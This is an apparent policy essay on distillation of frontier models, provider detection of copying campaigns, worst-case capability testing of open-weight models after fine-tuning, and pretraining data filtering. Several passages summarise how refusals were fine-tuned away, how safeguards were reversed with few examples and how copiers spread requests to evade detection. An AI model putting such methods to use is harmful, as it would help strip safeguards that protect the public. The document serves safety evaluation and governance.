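Moonshot denies that Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July, owes its gains to distillation. It told Chinese media that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that month that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while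 evading detection.

Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations looked for evidence in the models themselves by putting 90 questions to several open-weight models, The Indian Express reported in August. When they gave Kimi K3 the first few words of a closed model's hidden trace, it often continued in ways strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude.

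The researchers stressed that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could have picked up the style from Claude outputs that others had posted online, or from a third model trained on them. Developers train on each other's models. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for Inkling.

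To prove copying, a government would need to show that a developer collected the outputs, trained on them, and gained the ability in question from that training. Account records can establish that the developer collected the outputs, and similar outputs from its own model are suggestive evidence that it trained on them. To show how much the training contributed, someone would have to retrain the model without the copied data, which only the accused developer could do.

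People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, a US official said Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

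### What detection by volume can stop

A prompt sent to collect training data can look like any other. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt is normal on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Limits on individual accounts don't help much, because copiers can spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts work out to about 670 exchanges per account. The Moonshot requests in its September report averaged fewer than six per account per day, and the July attempts on OpenAI averaged about four per user over two days. Many ordinary customers send far more. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, for instance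 from shared payment methods or identical timing.

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. But copiers can replace accounts quickly. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of genuine customers. It also says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

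This kind of detection works best against a company that wants a broad range of a frontier model's abilities and needs a lot of data to get them. It works badly against small projects:

| Project | Outputs used or collected | Compared with the smallest campaign Anthropic named |
|---|---|---|
| s1, final training set | 1,000 traces | 1/150 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2024 | About 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 | 1/30 |
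| s1, full pool before selection | 59,029 traces | About 2/5 |
| DeepSeek, as alleged by Anthropic | Over 150,000 exchanges | 1 |

The Straits Times reports that the Shanghai researchers used their 5,000 answers to build 10,750 training examples in two languages and further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. If a provider investigated every customer who received 1,000 long answers, it would investigate a great many people who use the product for work.

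Some developers can copy a model without using the provider's systems. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* describes developers buying logs of other people's conversations with frontier models. Those people were legitimate users, so their accounts showed nothing unusual. Anyone can also download a dataset published by an earlier project, such as s1's 1,000 examples, and train on it without querying the teacher model.

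Detected campaigns may fall because copiers have moved to sources the provider can't see, so a regulator shouldn't take the fall as proof that copying has stopped. Slower improvement in the accused developers' models would be better evidence, although chip shortages can also cause it.

There are early signs of a slowdown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and expected new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to push the release into 2027. But the safeguards haven't stopped Z.AI from releasing new models. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model and, the company claims, matches models around three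 or four times its size.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Lin that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing would, because such measures interfere with post-training for intermediate releases. Limits on computing would matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, a copier without closed models' traces could still produce the next base model, and others could then fine-tune it with whatever traces they had.

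### Punishing the fraud or the technique

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. For example, suppose an ability would cost a company $50 million to develop independently and $1 million to copy. Defences that made copying ten times more expensive would still leave a saving of $40 million. RAND therefore suggests that governments may need broader policy tools.

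That's a good argument against relying on safeguards for deterrence, but a few months' delay or a weaker copy can still be worth having.

A ban on distillation would go too far. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing it, as the US think tank CNAS (2026) notes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation in August as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has a commercial interest in open models, but a ban would have prevented s1, which supports his point about the wider ecosystem.

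In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues for punishing the fraud used in distillation campaigns rather than distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fake identities and systems built to evade security controls are easier to define, and he thinks US laws on computer fraud and wire fraud already cover them. He expects that stopping these campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

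Fedasiuk doubts that the copying legally counts as "intellectual property theft", because US copyright law doesn't protect text that no human wrote. He prefers trade-secret law. To the objection that a company can't keep secret what it sells to millions of customers, he replies that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which a copier can extract only by collecting answers systematically and at scale. A court might accept that argument for 13 million exchanges through fake accounts. The argument would be much harder to make against someone who saved 1,000 answers from an ordinary subscription, although that could still breach the provider's terms.

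His approach seems the most workable because it targets large deceptive operations and leaves most researchers alone. But it doesn't cover copying that involves no deception, and a developer that buys conversation logs from a willing seller may not have lied to anyone. Contracts can cover some of these cases. OpenAI's revised usage policy, in force since 20 November, forbids using the company's models or their outputs to help build a substitute for them. The ban covers generating training data, writing tasks, grading answers and selecting data, even for somebody else's model. Whether a free mathematics model like s1 counts as a substitute would depend on how OpenAI interprets the rule.

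Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. When Anthropic made its claims in February, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a notably sceptical reaction. A few months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Fedasiuk's answer is that the authors could sue, while Anthropic has nowhere to make Moonshot pay. That is a fair point about remedies, but it doesn't settle what companies should be free to train on.

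China's government rejects the accusations and has promised countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. It was more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials there called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy also encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but doesn't tell companies to copy American models. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

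The US government has so far threatened more than it has done. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts exports to listed companies, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying. In September US authorities publicly accused six Chinese companies of this, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended ways for American developers to detect and prevent it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. The rule that took effect on 19 November, with further guidance on 1 December, restricts access to computing power but doesn't regulate distillation itself.

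Sanctions also could not withdraw a model whose weights are already public. They would mainly discourage the next campaign, and for that the government has to be able to show that it has accused the right company. Fedasiuk wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a similar independent body, to develop ways to verify an attack and distinguish it from training on openly available data. Such a body could examine a provider's records in confidence, hear the accused company's explanation and publish its standard of proof. So far, the public evidence has come mainly from competitors of the accused companies.

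## Estimating what others could make an open model do

Developers usually test the version of a model that they plan to release, but once the weights are public, others can make many more versions. In Sun and colleagues' re-run, fine-tuning the Qwen model behind s1 for about $20 raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 14.6% to 56.3%. An evaluator who tested only Alibaba's version would have badly underestimated what others could make it do.

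Refusals can hide even more of what a model can do. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned version scored higher than experts, whose score OpenAI puts at about 20%.

An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the best version that somebody else could make. For a model *M* and a budget *B*, this reachable capability is:

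*R(M, B) = the highest S(m) among all versions m that someone could make from M for at most B*

*S* is the score on a test of the dangerous ability. Nobody can try every possible modification, so experiments can only give a lower bound on *R*. *R* can also rise after release, as it did for Qwen when R1's traces became available.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also consider testing such modifications necessary, because fine-tuning can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards.

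### Making the estimate

The evaluator first has to choose what actor and budget to assume. There is a case for assuming a capable, well-funded actor, even though most misusers probably have small budgets, because one skilled person can fine-tune a model and post it online for everyone else. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

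The budget should have a limit, though, because an actor who could build an equally good model from scratch doesn't need the release. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. That is a rough ceiling for the computing budget, although building the model also takes expertise that money can't quickly buy.

Evaluators should next fine-tune the model for the ability of concern, since a mathematics fine-tune like s1 would be a poor test of biological risk. They should make one version that no longer refuses and another that also has training in the dangerous subject, and report the results for both. The first version's results show how capable the model already was, and the difference between the two shows how much skill the extra training added. Evaluators should keep both versions private.

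The evaluator should then give the model the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line, and plenty of computing for each task. The computing costs little compared with the harm a successful attack could do. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's list price of $3.48 per million output tokens, 100 million tokens cost $348. The number of attempts should match the attack, with hundreds for someone searching their own copy of a program for flaws and far fewer for someone attacking a live network.

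The next step is to compare the new model with models that people can already use. If one of them is equally capable, withholding the new one may achieve little. Ideally the evaluator would fine-tune the comparison models too, since an attacker could do the same. Fine-tuning them all multiplies the work, so evaluators are tempted to skip it.

Finally, the evaluator should add a margin for methods that don't exist yet. One way to express it comes from CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which estimates a model's ability *θ* and a task's difficulty *δ* from the results of many models on many tasks. The chance of success is then:

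*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

Under this formula, a fixed increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose the best fine-tuned version solves 10% of the tasks, so its odds are 1 to 9. A margin that triples the odds raises the estimate to 25%, and one that multiplies them by ten raises it to about 53%.

Qwen's results suggest roughly how large the margin should be. Training it on R1's traces instead of Gemini's raised its AIME score from 35.8% to 56.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. A threefold margin would have covered that improvement. But this is one model on one mathematics test, and the calculation is approximate because it averages over problems of different difficulty. A regulator could also start from the compute-equivalent gains discussed earlier, which are just as uncertain.

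### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

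OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good RL infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget who couldn't build a comparable model. They made a version of the open model that didn't refuse harmful requests, then used OpenAI's own RL methods to train further versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version could browse the web. The cybersecurity version practised on hacking-contest problems and could use a browser and a command line.

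Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its own "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuning substantially improved scores on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On OpenAI's four main tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but another came close on most tests.

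Separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio were less favourable to release. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. The paper's summary that the model underperformed o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The improvement on professional-level contest problems was small enough to be due to chance, and every version did worse than o3. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse could not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on good ideas too soon.

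Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT and several ways of using more compute per problem, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional problems at least once.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and published the weights.

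The cybersecurity conclusion looks well supported for the methods of the time, because the model was weak and several kinds of extra effort barely improved it. The biology conclusion was less clear. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the gpt-oss tests and noted that o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of the four biology tests. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the fourth test, which involved finding mistakes in protocols.

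METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine by its own count and eight by METR's. Of the nine that METR counted as not adopted, four were for additional tests. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can see that the model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but they can't tell how far it was from the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it.

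METR's review was also limited to recommending changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR notes that the assumed attackers did not include better-funded groups. A biology start-up could extensively retrain the model for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then build on.

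### What evaluators tested in 2026

Developers and government institutes also tested several large open-weight releases in 2026, but in the assessments below they examined fine-tuning less thoroughly than OpenAI did.

| Model | Published tests | Fine-tuning for harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | UK AISI and CAISI: writing exploits and attacking a simulated company network | None reported | Biology |
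| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI: nine tests of hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics; AISI: further cyber tests | None reported | Biological misuse |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Meta: chemistry and biology | None reported | Direct tests for cyber and loss-of-control ratings |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | The developer and four outside organisations: a wide range of harms | Versions that didn't refuse | Training for dangerous abilities |

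UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

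K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks, so refusals probably didn't lower its scores much. But the assessment doesn't show what K3 could do after training on hacking tasks. It was also preliminary, and the institutes ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's plan to test K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

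CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and a fixed number of tokens per task. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. But the estimate is about competition, and the science tests measured general expertise, which is weak evidence of how much the model could help someone make a weapon after fine-tuning.

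Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates it as moderate risk or lower in chemistry and biology, based on Meta's tests. Glimmer scored 37.0% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 43.5% for Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 and 48.0% for K3. Meta didn't test cyber and loss-of-control risks separately for this assessment, but inferred those ratings from Muse Spark, the stronger model it had distilled Glimmer from.

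The inference is reasonable for Glimmer as released, but doesn't cover what others can do with the weights. A student model can be weaker than its teacher at release and overtake it in one subject after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning enabled s1 to outperform some much more expensive models in mathematics. To rule this out for hacking, Meta would have to fine-tune Glimmer for hacking and test it.

**Inkling.** Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the most thorough of the four assessments. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, one of the four outside organisations, tested the same subjects.

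Thinking Machines calls this an attempt to find worst-case capabilities, but it describes only training the models to comply. Part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from training in the subject, which this approach would miss. The company also gives no scores for the versions that didn't refuse, so readers can't judge how close those models came to a dangerous level.

The risk an open model adds depends on who has the hardware to run it as well as on its test scores, a point Thinking Machines makes about its own release decision. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum requirement of 600 GB of graphics memory for the compressed version of Inkling. Muse Glimmer fits on a consumer card with 24 GB. Far more people can run and modify Glimmer, so it could add risk even if K3 is more capable.

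Most open-weight models get much less scrutiny than these four. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About a quarter had no safety-specific fields in their documentation. Safety sections often warned that a model might produce harmful content but did not explain how the model had been tested or under what conditions its safeguards failed.

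### How the estimate can be too low

A weak result can mean that the model is incapable or that the evaluator didn't try hard enough, and the score alone doesn't show which. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. A larger collection of expert-written tasks might have produced a more dangerous model.

Evaluators can reveal this problem by reporting results at several levels of effort. If doubling the training or the number of attempts still raises the score, the true limit is higher. If the score stops rising, the estimate is more credible, at least for that method. METR asked OpenAI for such plots, and OpenAI supplied them for one set of tests. They showed no gain from having the model answer many times and taking its most common answer. The plots rule out that easy improvement but give little evidence about the effect of better training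 data.

Estimates also become outdated as training methods improve. The gpt-oss study used the methods OpenAI had in mid-2025, but anyone who downloaded the model can keep applying newer ones. These could include fine-tuning on traces from stronger models that didn't exist at the time of the tests. Developers should therefore date their assessments and repeat them when a substantially better training method or teacher model appears. By then they can't withdraw the weights, but they can warn defenders and be more careful with their next release.

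An open-weight model can also be used to train other models, as when Shmidman and colleagues trained Mistral-Nemo on reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b. Testing only modified versions of gpt-oss would miss what its traces can add to other models.

Staged access can expose some of these mistakes while there's still time to correct them. Thinking Machines, which sells a service of this kind, proposes that a provider let outsiders fine-tune a model on its computers before it publishes the weights. The provider can watch what they achieve and cut off access if the result is dangerous. Outsiders may find a better method than the developer did, although an attacker has good reason to wait until the weights are published.

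### How the baseline rises

Comparing a new model with existing ones creates a different problem, because a published model can become part of the baseline whether or not anyone established that publishing it was safe. Meta argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats partly because larger open-weight models, such as K3, were more capable in chemistry and biology. But the joint British and American assessment of K3 hadn't covered those subjects.

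Suppose models start giving novices serious help with a weapon at a score of 55 on some test. Suppose also that developers will publish a model if it scores no more than 6 points above the best existing open-weight model, and that fine-tuning adds 8 points to every model.

| Model | As released | After fine-tuning | Gain over previous best | Six-point rule | Fixed limit of 55, after fine-tuning |
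|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing best | 40 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Release A | 46 | 54 | 6 | Publish | Publish |
| Release B | 52 | 60 | 6 | Publish | Withhold |
| Release C | 58 | 66 | 6 | Publish | Withhold |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, yet the best open-weight model has improved by 18 points in three releases. Fine-tuning takes B past the danger level, even though B scores only 52 as released. A developer that applied the fixed limit to the released versions would notice the problem one release too late. With a margin of 5 points for later methods, the fixed limit would have stopped A as well.

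Statistical noise makes the rise easy to miss. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 52 questions. Near a score of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points on each model's result and about 10 on the difference between two models, if the results are independent. If three developers in turn each released a model that scored six points higher than the one before, each could correctly report no significant improvement.

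Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds. However, they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in their comparison. This exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which made their test of added risk stricter, but it also understated how dangerous the existing models could become. In the example, this would mean comparing A's 54 with the existing model's 40, even though someone could already reach 48.

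The case for looking only at added risk is strongest when one developer decides alone. If B is already public, withholding an identical model deprives people of its benefits and protects almost nobody. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers have no common standard for open release, so one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. The least cautious capable developer then sets the baseline against which all the others measure added risk.

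A fixed limit therefore works best if several developers adopt the same one and apply it to fine-tuned versions. They could also agree to measure added risk against the best open-weight model on a fixed date. In the example, B would then count as a 12-point increase and C as an 18-point one. Either approach requires developers to publish the limit and the test it is based on, which OpenAI had not done for gpt-oss.

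## Deciding whether limits must be placed on the base model

If tests suggest that a fine-tuned version of a model could be dangerous, the developer can change how it trains the model, withhold the weights, or publish them and rely on controls elsewhere. The argument for acting before release has three steps:

1. Post-training is cheap and hard to observe.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. A limit that has to hold against outsiders must therefore be in the weights already, or take effect before their release.

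### Open and closed models

The first two steps hold for open-weight models. The final training run for s1 took seven GPU-hours, and nobody outside the team needed to know about it. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could undo a bad update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 but can't recall the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

The third step applies only if the limit really has to hold against outsiders. Most models can't do anything that would justify one.

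Fine-tuning a closed model can be just as cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. But the provider receives the training data, can test the result and can close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) treats this as the main difference between closed and open-weight models, since a provider can detect and reverse an attack on a hosted model. The argument from cheap fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a closed model needs limits in its weights. Such limits would be a second layer of protection if a user got past the provider's filters or someone stole the weights.

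### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon from the training data for the others.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list that included terms such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version, used only on the last 50 billion tokens, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

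The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense didn't fall.

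The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

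Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

These models were also weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers tested their factual knowledge, not their ability to carry out a project. Casper and colleagues note that results elsewhere are mixed. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work, but filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as rudeness often doesn't. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

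### Finer filters and larger models

Discarding whole documents wastes training data, because a long medical article may contain only a few sentences that need removing. This approach can also miss a dangerous sentence in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

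The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams and did only a little worse in biology. The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much fine-tuning.

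Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because unfiltered models improved more at medicine with size than filtered ones did. Two later projects found the same trend, one with language models of up to 5 billion parameters and one with protein models of up to 3 billion. These results are encouraging, but even Qwen2.5-32B is several times larger than any model tested.

Developers have so far published little about filtering for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for specific harms to future versions. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that models trained with plenty of compute and limited data can benefit even from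 documents with shuffled words. Mohri didn't study safety filters, but a developer running short of text will be reluctant to discard 8% of it.

### How much fine-tuning the limits withstand

The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* sound like a lot. By the formula used earlier for s1, training a model of that size on them takes:

*6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

That is about as much computing as s1's fine-tune. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of one such run at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They treat that much fine-tuning as enough to undo the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood it. Full recovery could therefore cost more, but even several times $50 is very little.

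O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would need experts willing to write it. However, one group could pay for such a collection and share it.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a case in which the data is easy to get. They used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. The team pretrained such models without viral proteins. As the models grew, their predictions for viral proteins improved only 36% as much as those of unfiltered models, while their predictions for other proteins improved 99% as much. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences then restored its performance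 for at most about $80.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, the resulting model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as one with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size.

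| Limit | Largest model | Fine-tuning applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: document filtering, biology | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Model resisted |
| Maiwald and colleagues: filtering, viral proteins | 3 billion | 12 to 20 H100-hours | Performance restored |
| Glarou and Jaggi: document filtering, medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
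| Glarou and Jaggi: token filtering, medicine | 1 billion | 0.23 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering and suppression, medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |

The rows use different measures. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them, which may explain why Glarou and Jaggi's filter seems to fail thousands of times sooner than O'Brien and colleagues'. At the end of their longest attack, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering. Even so, training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes one H100 about half a minute at 40% utilisation, so a twentyfold improvement matters much less than it would from a higher starting point.

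Token filtering also did less well in their experiments than in Rathi and Radford's. Undoing it took about twice as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, while Rathi and Radford's figures, for a model nearly twice the size, imply almost nine times as much.

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are weaker. *International AI Safety Report*, a November update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), cites research that reversed "unlearning" with fewer than 100 examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the refusals of 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. Each model's refusals failed under at least one kind of tampering, while the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. The paper also notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning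 steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred.

A regulator should therefore treat a claim of tamper resistance as provisional until outsiders have tried to break it. It should also ask for the test results in dollars and data required, because the number of training steps is little help in judging whether an attacker could afford the attack.

### Why a filter can't remove reasoning

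O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. If only a few thousand papers describe a laboratory technique, a developer can remove them and lose little else.

Reasoning is different because a model learns from mathematics, code, science and ordinary argument how to break down a problem, check a step and abandon a bad idea. The evidence on s1 suggested that the starting model has much of this ability before fine-tuning. A filter on the training data that removed the ability would have to remove the material that makes the model useful.

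Hacking falls somewhere between the two. Fixing a program and attacking it both involve looking for inputs that the programmer didn't expect. A developer could remove guides to known attacks, but a reasoning model that programs well could rediscover many of them by working at length. Bengio and colleagues give coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, and Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. OpenAI's distillation experiment is further evidence of this overlap, since traces of authorised, defensive work made a student model better at exploiting software.

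Filtering training data can keep a model from learning about some dangerous subjects, but it can't weaken the model's ability to reason about them once it has the facts. It works better for biology and chemistry than for cybersecurity, and it does almost nothing to limit a model's general ability to plan and carry out long tasks.

### A filtered model with a reasoning fine-tune and documents

Suppose a developer filters dangerous biology out of a large model and publishes the weights. Someone fine-tunes it on 1,000 mathematics traces for $20, then gives it a folder of scientific papers. To answer a hard question, the model needs the relevant facts and has to reason correctly from them:

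*chance of a right answer = chance of having the facts × chance of reasoning correctly*

The percentages below are invented.

| Version of the model | Has the facts | Reasons correctly | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Filtered | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Filtered, with reasoning fine-tune | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| The same, with papers that cover most of the facts | 90% | 80% | 72% |
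| The same, with papers that cover few of them | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Unfiltered, with reasoning fine-tune | 80% | 80% | 64% |

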